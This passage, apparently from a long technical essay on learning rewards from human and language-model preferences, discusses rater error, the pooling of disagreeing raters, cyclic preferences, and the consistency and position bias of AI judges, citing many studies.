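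The two papers are compatible because the guarantee in the first depends on which option is most likely, while the second is about how far the probabilities are from the assumed ones. The rater who picks the drafts 60%, 10% and 30% of the time still favours the best draft, even though her choices are far from softmax. The rater at 49.5% is very close to softmax but no longer favours the better draft. The second result is also a worst case. If one draft leads by two points, changing how often she picks it by one percentage point moves the inferred gap only from 2 to about 1.9. In both papers, a wrong σ still doesn't change the ranking.

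Raters may split almost evenly between two drafts because the drafts are almost equally good, in which case ranking them in the wrong order does little harm. But they may also split almost evenly because they can't see an important difference.

### How well people judge answers

In an experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Correct answers received an average rating of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations. If the ratings were roughly Gaussian, a correct answer would get a higher rating than an incorrect one only about 55% of the time. Each answer came with one of four indicators of the chatbot's confidence, and accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between the four indicators.

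In the softmax model, a 55% preference for the correct answer corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.2 points, even on a medical question where the wrong answer could do serious harm. A length bias of half a point per 100 words would cancel that gap if the incorrect answer were 40 words longer. The near-tie in the theorem is therefore realistic for raters who can't check the work.

If human errors follow a softmax, and people feel surest when the gap between two options seems largest, they should also be right most often when they feel surest. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports an experiment in which people saw pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by an AI model, tried to identify the human one, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Among people who received no feedback, each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of being right by about 13%, and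 at a confidence of 7 they did worse than chance. They seem to have relied on misleading cues. People who learned the correct answers as they went along were about as confident on average, but they were right more often when they felt sure.

The task had a known answer and didn't measure preferences, so the result is weak evidence of how often such errors occur in preference data. But it shows that people judging pairs can be wrong in a consistent direction, which more judgements from the same people wouldn't correct.

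Estimates of how much length affects human raters' choices vary widely. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds a "consistent but modest" tendency for people to choose longer responses, and the chosen responses were also slightly more positive in tone. Length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence on their own. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark covering several languages, reports much larger figures for some judgements. Human annotators preferred longer responses most often in Hindi, where they judged the longer response more relevant 85.6% of the time. The longer responses may often have been more relevant, so this figure doesn't measure bias alone.

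Raters also tend to favour responses that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed human comparison data and found that agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. People also sometimes chose a persuasive response that supported a misconception over a correct one. Agreement isn't always a fault, because users are often right.

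Researchers can separate such features by changing them one at a time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes instructions for making a response vaguer, and for making a vague response more specific at roughly the same length. If people's choices change between versions that differ only in vagueness, vagueness caused the change. The experiment can't show whether people value a broad overview or mistake it for a thorough answer.

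### Adding other kinds of feedback

An analyst can compare people's choices with other evidence of what they want. For example, a rater might pick long emails in comparisons but say she would rather read short ones. Skalse and Abate suggest combining behaviour with other sources of data. Ibarz and co-authors did this in 2018, when they trained agents to play Atari games from both demonstrations and comparisons.

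If the sources disagree, at least one assumption about how people express their preferences is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one. The rater's statements about emails are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them too. The analyst still has to decide whether the rater's statements or choices are the better guide to her preferences.

Yang and colleagues could make that decision because they had constructed the documents themselves and knew which version was meant to be better. Lawyers from the same group also scored the documents against rubrics. Those scores favoured the better version only 54.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% for direct comparisons. Without an intended order to check against, the researchers couldn't have told which kind of judgement to trust.

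### Learning the error from known answers

Researchers can identify raters' errors when they know the right answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a task in which raters label sentences as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, and the researchers already have the correct labels. Other researchers have watched people perform tasks with known rewards and estimated how random their choices were, or what they wrongly believed about the task's dynamics.

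A more ambitious approach is to learn the entire pattern of error. In 2019, Shah and co-authors trained a neural network to predict an agent's policy from its reward, using examples in which they knew both. For a new policy, they then searched for the reward that would make the network reproduce it. They also tried a version without known rewards, which started from a nearly rational planner and adapted it to the behaviour. They concluded that learning the planner involved serious practical difficulties.

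Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, learn the mapping in the opposite direction, from behaviour to rewards. Each training task comes with examples of behaviour and a sample of states labelled with their true rewards. One network summarises the behaviour, and a second uses that summary to predict the reward in a given state. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions. The networks can then infer the rewards for a new task from behaviour alone.

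This method works without a theory of why people err. If every demonstrator reaches left when the goal is on the right, and vice versa, behaviour alone would suggest the opposite objective, but the network can learn to reverse the direction after a few labelled tasks. Consistent errors are easier to handle than random ones because they preserve the information about the goal. Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network trained to its optimum, the predicted reward approaches the average of the true rewards that could have led to the observed behaviour. A policy that is optimal for this average achieves the highest expected true reward possible given the information in that behaviour.

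They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it at a goal. The demonstrator only gestured towards the goal and never picked anything up. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the goal, policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for those trained on the true rewards. Three methods that imitate the demonstrator scored zero or less. On Shah and co-authors' test, a set of simple grid worlds with biased demonstrators, the new method did at least as well as theirs in every condition.

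The good results required a lot of labelled data. In the main experiments, the networks learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. In a harder version, where the arm circled around the wrong position, training on this much data gave a score of 0.78 on picking and placing. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, the score fell to 0.02. When the labelled states missed regions that the policy later explored, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks there, which the policy exploited. The demonstrators were all computer programs whose errors the researchers had designed.

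To use this method on raters, a developer would collect judgements of responses whose quality is known, learn how the judgements relate to quality, and apply the result to responses of unknown quality. Schwarzer and colleagues require the behaviour to come from the same distribution in both cases, and human judgement may not meet this condition. Suppose a rater adds 0.2 points per 100 words when she can check an answer, but a full point when she can't, because she takes length as a sign of care. A correction learned from the answers she can check would remove only a fifth of the bias from the others. A developer could instead use questions that are too hard for the rater but have known answers, and would then have to assume that she makes the same errors on questions nobody has solved.

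## Whose objective is learned when many raters are pooled?

Two raters can judge without error and still disagree because they want different things. Classical theory mostly avoided this problem by studying one chooser, such as Harold Zurcher. Zeng and colleagues describe the standard model of choice as having a single decision maker who can compare any two options and whose preferences are transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

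Economists with data from many people often modelled how preferences varied among them. In the mixed logit model, each commuter chooses according to a softmax rule but has her own weights on time and price, and the analyst estimates how those weights are distributed across the population. Dunker, Hoderlein and Kaido (2022), in *Nonparametric Identification of Random Coefficients in Endogenous and Heterogeneous Aggregate Demand Models*, give conditions under which an analyst can identify such a distribution from market data without assuming its shape.

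Standard reward models are closer to the taxi study, which fitted one set of weights to 25 drivers. The training records don't identify the rater, so the model learns one score per response for all raters.

### A cycle among consistent raters

Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them C, A, B, the second B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

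No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split in every comparison, although one response in each pair wins two times out of three. More comparisons from the same raters would not improve the fit. A developer who saw only the scores would conclude that the raters have no preference among the responses, even though every rater has a clear favourite.

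### A slight majority and a strong minority

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a different problem. A company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, using feedback from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

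Suppose 55% of students prefer answer A, which leaves out the grant, by 1 point, and 45% prefer answer B, which explains it, by 5 points. If every student always picks the answer she prefers, A wins 55% of comparisons and the reward model scores it 0.2 points higher. But averaged over all students, B is better by 0.45 × 5 − 0.55 × 1 = 1.7 points.

The result improves if the students make mistakes. Under softmax choice with σ = 1, students in the first group pick A only 73% of the time, while those in the second pick B more than 99% of the time. B then wins about 60% of comparisons and comes out 0.4 points ahead, which is the right order but still far too small a gap. The strength of the students' preferences affects the data only because students with weaker preferences make more mistakes.

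If the second group preferred B by 1 point instead of 5, A would be better on average, but students who never err would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation has the same limitation. The paper argues that average reward is the best target for a single policy, and that reaching it requires more information about the raters.

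But average reward is a debatable target because it requires a point of reward to mean the same for every student. Softmax choices give each student's utilities only in units of her own σ, so an analyst has to decide how those units compare before averaging the utilities.

### Pooling as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week, or the instructions she received. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count here is the share of comparisons it would win, averaged over all the responses it could face.

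The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change in a response's score can't make the recorded choices more probable. For each response A, this means

Σ P(A over B) = Σ 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))),

where both sums run over all responses B, and a response ties with itself. The left side is how often A actually wins, and the right side is how often the model predicts it will. Since the right side increases with r(A), a response has a higher score exactly when it wins more often on average.

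The theorem assumes that data are unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that scores can take any value. It also includes a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change their order. Real preference data satisfy these conditions only roughly.

Averaging over opponents can make the order of two responses depend on a third. Suppose that three raters out of five rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, which averages 70%, so the fitted model scores B about 0.3 points above A. Without C in the data, A would score higher than B, even though nobody prefers C to B. In voting theory, A is a Condorcet winner because it beats every other response head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such a winner among the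 known defects of Borda's rule.

For a reward model, the other candidates are the responses the developer chose to compare. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the scores therefore depend on the policy that wrote those responses. If a later policy stopped producing responses like C, retraining could put A on top even if no rater had changed her mind.

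Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three who like A best falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B would win only 40% of its comparisons and A would come first.

Suppose raters' deviations from the average utility are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooling then does rank responses by average utility, apart from some unusual distributions. In the Pell Grant example, the deviations aren't independent, because the students who most want the answer with the grant are also the ones worst served by the answer without it.

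More generally, they showed that the Borda count replaces a rater's utility for each response with its percentile among all her utilities, then averages the percentiles. This gives little weight to very strong preferences, which hurts students who need the grant but also limits the influence of a few people with extreme views.

### What disagreement can reveal

Suppose response A wins half of its comparisons with response B. This could be because every rater's opinion wavers from day to day, because half of the raters always prefer A and half always prefer B, or because all of them think the responses are equally good but the rating form didn't allow ties. A developer might offer two versions in the second case, but doing so would be pointless in the others.

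Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that we can't distinguish these three cases from anonymous forced choices. Asking the same people again can help us tell them apart. Two different raters disagree half the time in all three cases, but a rater with a lasting preference never disagrees with herself. We can therefore measure how much disagreement is lasting by subtracting the rate at which raters disagree with themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other. Adding a "no preference" button identifies the third case. The subtraction assumes that a rater's second answer is independent of her first once we know her taste, which would be false if she remembered her first answer. A lasting difference between raters may also come from a lasting bias in one of them.

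It is easier to learn that raters' tastes differ than to learn how they differ. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that one pairwise choice per rater can't determine the distribution of tastes, even with infinitely many raters. For example, suppose 70% of raters value length at one point per 100 words and 30% dislike it just as much. In another population, 40% value length at one point per 100 words and 60% don't care. In both populations, an email that is 100 words longer wins 59% of the time, and the win rates also match exactly for every other difference in length. An analyst who sees only these choices can't tell whether a minority of raters want short emails.

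A choice among emails of 100, 200 and 300 words can separate the two populations, because people who prefer shorter or longer emails rarely choose the middle one. Under softmax choice, the 200-word email gets 24% of the votes in the first population and 30% in the second.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from economics, where Fox and co-authors proved it in 2012 for the mixed logit model. Each rater only needs to pick her favourite of three or more responses, once. The other conditions are stricter. Her reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and she must choose according to the softmax formula. The features must vary freely in every direction around zero, the responses she sees must not depend on her tastes, and extreme tastes must be rare enough in the population.

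Pairwise comparisons are sometimes enough. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that if there are exactly two types of rater, each following the Bradley–Terry formula, comparisons of five or more responses nearly always determine both sets of scores. Five is a natural threshold because four responses give six pairs but seven unknowns (three score differences for each type, plus the share of raters in each), while five give ten pairs and nine unknowns. The exceptions have measure zero, meaning that scores drawn at random would almost never produce one. The 70–30 population is an exception because its two types have exactly opposite tastes.

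Asking about three responses isn't always enough either. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) considered raters who build a ranking by softmax choice, picking a favourite, then a favourite among the rest. They proved that even complete rankings of the same 2k − 1 responses can't identify k types of rater, so two types require at least four responses. Fox and co-authors' theorem avoids this limit by using many different sets of three responses and assuming that known features connect them.

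Even when these conditions hold, the data may only weakly determine the distribution of tastes. *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2020) shows that in the mixed logit model, the share of people with a taste below a given level is "irregularly" identified, so analysts can't count on halving the error by collecting four times as much data, as they can with an ordinary average.

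### Learning a separate policy for each type

If raters fall into a few types, a developer can try to sort them. Chidambaram and colleagues start with one copy of the language model for each type. For each rater, they use the probability of her choices under each copy to calculate the probability that she belongs to each type. They then train every copy on all the choices, giving more weight to those from raters who probably belong to its type, and repeat the two steps.

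The method was tested on simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each rater made one choice among phrases describing a person, picking the one that suited her best. The table shows, for each personality, the percentage of held-out comparisons that the best copy predicted correctly.

| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
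| All raters pooled | 53 | 51 | 67 |
| Types inferred from choices between two | 52 | 55 | 65 |
| Types inferred from choices among three | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| Types known, with more data | 76 | 77 | 71 |

Choices among three helped the opposed groups, as the theory predicts, but most of the benefit of knowing the types remained out of reach.

The method requires the developer to guess the number of types and to find out which type a new user belongs to. If the developer can't identify a user's type, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the copies into one policy that keeps the largest loss to any group small. In an experiment with simulated respondents from four countries, the worst-off group got 1.73 points less reward from this policy than from one trained for that group alone. Under pooled training, the worst-off group's loss was 3.18 points.

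### Giving each response a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep one model for everyone but let it predict a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. As with the distributions of ratings described earlier, a wide spread can be a sign of disagreement.

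They tried this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful, without telling the model which was which. They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, written to trick a chatbot into producing something harmful. An ordinary pooled reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. A model that gave each response a distribution of scores did so 32% of the time when they used the average score, but only 13% when they used a score near the bottom of the distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66% either way, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

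So most of the protection came from choosing to be cautious about responses that people judge differently. That caution makes sense when people disagree about harm, but it would also penalize a joke that only some users enjoy. The method draws the scores of two responses, A and B, independently, even though one rater judges both. It can therefore show that raters disagree about each response, but not that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B. In the Gaussian version, the response with the higher mean score always wins the majority, so majority preferences still cannot form a cycle.

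### Replacing the score with a game

Munos and colleagues replace the single score with a model that takes two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. This model can represent cyclic preferences. Since there are no scores to maximise, they look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit a response and the preferred one wins. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that adding a KL penalty makes the equilibrium unique.

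For the three raters in the cycle, the equilibrium is to give each response a third of the time. If the share of raters who rank the responses A, B, C rises to 34% and the other two rankings fall to 33% each, the equilibrium moves slightly, to 34% A, 32% B and 34% C. The Bradley–Terry model would now score A a little above the rest, and a policy that maximised the score would always give A. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the equilibrium better reflects the diversity of preferences. The contrast arises partly because the example here leaves out the KL penalty. With the penalty, a policy trained on the scores would also change gradually.

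The equilibrium also picks A in the five-rater example, whether or not C is available. But it doesn't help the students who need the Pell Grant. Answer A beats answer B 55% of the time, so without a KL penalty the equilibrium policy always gives A, however much the other 45% lose.

A flexible model of preferences may also fail to represent something simple, such as one response that beats everything in a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that this can happen to an earlier model that represents responses as vectors. They therefore split the log odds that A beats B into two parts,

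r(A) − r(B) + c(A, B),

where r is an ordinary score and c describes cycles, with c(B, A) = −c(A, B). For the three raters above, the scores are equal and c is log 2, or 0.69, in favour of A over B, B over C, and C over A.

On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, this raised average accuracy over Bradley–Terry from 55.9% to 57.6% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 70.1% to 71.0% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Huang and colleagues also trained policies against each kind of preference model. With a 9-billion-parameter policy, their full method won 52% of comparisons on a benchmark judged by a language model, while a Bradley–Terry version won 49%. They also changed the training algorithm, so the cyclic term may not account for the whole difference.

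### When one score is enough

The small gains on RewardBench 2 also support pooling. If cycles were common there, a model that can't represent them should do much worse. Many of the questions test facts, mathematics or safety, where people mostly agree on which answer is better. The lawyers' pooled judgements in the previous section also came close to the intended order of the documents.

A single score is simple to train and takes little compute to use, since a developer can score a thousand responses one at a time instead of comparing half a million pairs. Pooling also trains one model on every comparison, whereas splitting raters into types leaves less data for each type and assigns some of the data to the wrong type.

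A pooled model can predict choices well even when people differ. In the four-country experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated respondents from opinion polls on topics such as politics and religion. The pooled model correctly predicted an average of 73.0% of choices across the countries, compared with 73.5% for the models with inferred types and 74.0% for models trained on each country's own data. But the pooled policy still left the worst-off group 3.18 points short, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed most of that group's loss.

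## What changes when a language model gives the feedback?

A developer can avoid pooling raters by having one language model judge every comparison. The model can label far more pairs than people could and can follow written instructions about what to value. Whoever writes those instructions then decides questions that pooling would have settled, such as whether a chatbot should mention the Pell Grant.

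In December 2022, Yuntao Bai and co-authors at Anthropic used this approach, which they called constitutional AI, to train a chatbot to be harmless. They wrote 16 principles in ordinary language. First, a model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers according to a principle and rewrote them. The researchers then trained it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model read a request, two responses and a principle, and chose one of the responses. The researchers used the model's probability for each choice as a label, fitted a reward model to the labels, and trained the chatbot against it in the usual way. People still judged which responses were helpful.

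Developers now also use such a model, usually called a judge, to score responses directly during training, often against a rubric. Some judges are trained on human preferences. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) uses examples that contain a prompt, two responses, a label for the preferred one, and a person's explanation of the preference in a sentence or two. In a variant, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a rubric for each example, and these rubrics were on average about eight times as long as the person's explanation.

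When developers fit a reward to a language model's choices, they are inverting that model's judgement under one written instruction. If they change the instruction from "pick the more polite email" to "pick the more useful email", the same model yields a different reward. The reward also reflects anything else that affects the model's choices, such as which email comes first.

### Reading preferences directly

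To choose its next token, a language model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then draws a token with probability proportional to exp(logit/τ), where τ is the temperature setting. If a judge has to answer with a single token, A or B, an analyst with access to the logits can calculate its choice probabilities. Suppose the logit is 2 for the short email to the professor and 1 for the long one. At τ = 1, the judge picks the short email 73% of the time. To estimate the same probability for a person to within three percentage points, an analyst would need about 840 independent judgements of the same pair.

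Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that token sampling is exactly McFadden's random utility model. Drawing a token at temperature τ is equivalent to adding an independent Gumbel shock, multiplied by τ, to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. Rust had to assume the distribution of Harold Zurcher's shocks, but a language model's randomness comes from the sampling procedure, so the analyst knows its distribution and scale. Lowering τ to 0.5 raises the short email's share to 88% without changing the logits.

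But the equivalence holds for any softmax output, even that of an untrained network. Within one prompt, each token has a single logit, so the implied preferences can't form a cycle, and the odds between two tokens don't depend on a third. A judge that gives three extra points to whichever response comes first also fits the formula. Using the log of the policy as a reward had the same weakness, because it fits any behaviour. An analyst has to check that the logits stay the same when the order, the wording or the other options change before treating them as a measure of what a judge values.

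### Twelve models choose portfolios

Buchanan and Foster ran these checks on seven open models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet but none of the strongest current models. Each model chose between portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation, and in the main experiment it answered without reasoning first.

The researchers presented each pair in both orders to separate preference from position. Suppose a model favours portfolio X by 1 point and whichever option comes first by 2. X then leads by 3 when it comes first and trails by 1 when it comes second. The average of 3 and −1 is 1, which is the model's preference for X. An investor who asks only once doesn't get this correction. The model would recommend X 95% of the time if it came first and only 27% if it came second.

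The table gives the range of scores across the twelve models, where 1 is perfect. All but the last row use the corrected preferences.

| Test | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | 0.857 (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 1.000 (four models) |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 0.122 (Gemma 4 31B) | 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
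| Treats two identical portfolios equally | 0.000 (three models) | 0.836 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

The transitivity score is the share of cases in which a model that favoured A over B and B over C also favoured A over C. To test independence, the researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two. A model would score 0.122 if this changed the odds between the first two by a factor of about 15, and 0.920 if it changed them by about 17%. The softmax formula doesn't prevent such changes, because a third option changes the prompt and the network computes new logits. A developer who shows a judge four responses instead of two may therefore get a different reward gap between the same two responses.

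The independence scores partly reflect how strongly each model responds to anything. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score, but its logits also responded least to the portfolios' returns and risks, while Gemma 4 31B's responded most. When Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of one model to have the same preferences at different strengths, the score fell from 0.948 to 0.496 as the strength increased fourfold.

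The order of the options mattered most when they were close in quality. Among the seven open models, order never determined the choice when one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk. It determined 14% of choices when a higher return came with more risk, and 42% when the researchers had matched the portfolios to be about equally good. Feedback training involves many close comparisons, since both responses often come from the same policy.

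### Same portfolios, different wording

The researchers then fitted a quadratic utility to the choices,

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures aversion to risk. For the open models, this formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the corrected logit gaps. The fit was looser for the proprietary models, whose preferences the researchers mostly had to estimate from repeated choices. Every model was averse to risk, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. Consider a risky portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and a safe one with 5% and 10%. A model favours the risky one if β is below about 0.0057, so different models would give an investor different advice.

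One model could also give different advice depending on the wording. For Llama 3.1 8B, β was 0.0091 when the options were written as sentences. With the same numbers in a compact list, β fell to 0.00015, which is almost indifference to risk. The model's transitivity score was at least 0.99 in both formats, so its choices were consistent within each format but implied different objectives. The effect on its choices was small because its preferences were weak. The fitted formula implies that it would pick the risky portfolio described above 47% of the time in one format and 52% in the other. For Gemma 4 31B, β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three formats tested.

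Language models that rate one text at a time may be more sensitive to wording than those that compare texts. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) asked several models to rate how strongly texts express various values, on a scale from −10 to 10. Ratings of the same text varied widely between models, sometimes in sign, and changed with paraphrasing. Rankings were more stable and agreed better with human annotations.

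People are also sensitive to wording. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators gave different harm ratings to equivalent requests that were worded differently. One possible reason is that a question about "boron control systems" in a nuclear reactor sounds more alarming than one about "boron levels".

Many judges now reason before they answer, which makes their probabilities harder to interpret. The probability of A is an average over the lines of reasoning the model might have written, and the analyst can only sample some of them. The answer may be almost certain given any one line of reasoning. Bai and co-authors found that their judge's probabilities after reasoning were usually close to 0 or 1, and they got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%. That limit caps the reward gap implied by a label at 0.4 points, however much better one response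 is.

Reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the effect of position. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning first, the effect grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 points in favour of the first option. But *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a study by Tak and co-authors in which models that used more reasoning tokens satisfied the axioms of rational choice more often.

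### Cycles that one ordering can't explain

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found more inconsistency. They had seven open models compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car, which of two cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders.

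In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Since a few cycles might arise by chance, Chawla and colleagues tested a stricter condition, called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it has one score for each item and adds independent noise with the same distribution to every score, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A model that picks A over C only 60% of the time fails this test, even though its choices don't form a cycle.

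Chawla and colleagues compared the average shortfall with what sampling error would produce under a single ordering. For nearly every model and task, the shortfall was larger than chance could produce, and this held within each combination of wording and order. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

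Gemma 4 31B, which both studies tested, scored 0.968 for transitivity in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio study but failed the stricter test on all four of Chawla and colleagues' tasks. The results are compatible because Buchanan and Foster checked only the direction of each preference, after averaging over the two orders. The model with probabilities of 70%, 80% and 60% would pass their test. Portfolios also vary in only two numbers, which a simple formula can combine, whereas jokes and people vary in many ways.

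A developer who only wants to keep the best of several responses needs the directions of the judge's preferences to be consistent. But a Bradley–Terry reward model also uses the sizes of the probabilities. In this example, it would multiply the odds of A over B and B over C and predict that A beats C 90% of the time. If the judge picks A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores can match all three probabilities.

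Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several orderings and that each answer draws on one of them. This could produce cycles, just as majority votes can even when each voter's preferences are consistent. They fitted a mixture of up to five orderings, which in most cases predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ordering. The improvement was largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives.

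Several orderings needn't mean several sets of values, though. Two of the orderings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, actually the 19th-largest US city, as the third-largest, while the main one ranked it 41st out of 50. The mixture also doesn't explain everything. For Gemma 4 31B, the fitted mixture had only one ordering for the car dilemmas, although the earlier test had rejected a single ordering for the same data.

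The test also assumes that the noise is the same for every item. Suppose A, B and C have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 for A and B but 3 for C. A then beats B almost every time but beats C only 75% of the time, which violates the condition even though there is only one ordering. Correlated noise, as in the example of the red and blue buses, could also produce violations, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish correlated noise from several orderings. But unequal Gaussian noise alone can't produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, because the item with the higher average wins more than half the time.

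### Utilities for five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted a model that allows unequal noise by giving each outcome its own mean and variance. They asked 23 language models to choose between outcomes from a list of 500 descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and averaged the results over both orders of presentation. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of preferences among three outcomes formed cycles. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

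Their most striking results were exchange rates between lives. GPT-4o appeared to value one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States. To calculate such rates, the researchers fitted the utility of saving N people from each country as

U(N) = a log N + b.

If two countries have the same a but their values of b differ by d, the exchange rate is exp(d/a). The rate can therefore be large because nationality strongly affects the model's preferences (large d) or because the number of lives barely affects them (small a).

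The exchange rates also depended on forcing the model to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparisons between countries with and without a neutral option. GPT-4o again valued lives unequally when it had to choose, but consistently valued them equally when the neutral option was available. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) also found that the prompt mattered in choices between names, cities and numbers, with some prompts activating a given preference and others suppressing it.

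Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether such preferences affect anything besides the choices themselves. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted held-out choices with 94% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of language models preferred the entries written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The panel preferred entries written after an explicit request for effort 77% of the time, so the models could do better work. The models might not have taken the imaginary sponsor seriously, although their entries were worse when winning would fund a harmful cause.

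A judge doesn't need to act on its preferences outside the comparisons it makes. But the results on neutral options and prompts apply directly to feedback, because a developer has to choose the question's format and wording.

### Testing and training for consistency

Andrews points out that a developer can apply Afriat's test to a model's purchases from imaginary budgets without knowing any correct answers. In a study by Yiting Chen and co-authors that Andrews reviews, GPT-3.5 had an average efficiency index above 0.997 in all four domains, higher than people's in comparable experiments. But each task involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets. Later researchers found that giving a model a role, such as a biotechnology expert, made its choices much less consistent.

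Another approach is to keep the facts of a decision the same and change how the payoffs appear. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) presents each case in eight ways, repeating the evidence word for word. It also asks the model separately how likely the event is, which helps distinguish a mistaken belief from an inconsistent choice.

Andrews proposes turning such tests into training penalties. In the budget test, the penalty would be one minus the efficiency index, so the shopper with the swapped prices would receive a penalty of 0.2. The penalty measures only inconsistency. A model that always spends half its money on each good is consistent, so it would receive no penalty even if it ignored what the goods were. Andrews therefore proposes using these penalties alongside other training signals.

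Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B for consistency. They chose a target level of risk aversion, β, and penalised the model when its logit gaps departed from the quadratic formula, when it favoured an option because of its position, when a worse third option changed the odds between the other two, and when its preferences formed cycles. On new portfolios, the model trained towards β = 0.0045 had an estimated β of 0.00456. Its independence score was 0.800, up from 0.587 in an earlier version trained without the full set of penalties, but its transitivity score fell from 0.999 to 0.958. They tested only portfolio choices, so it is unclear whether the training would make a judge of emails more consistent.

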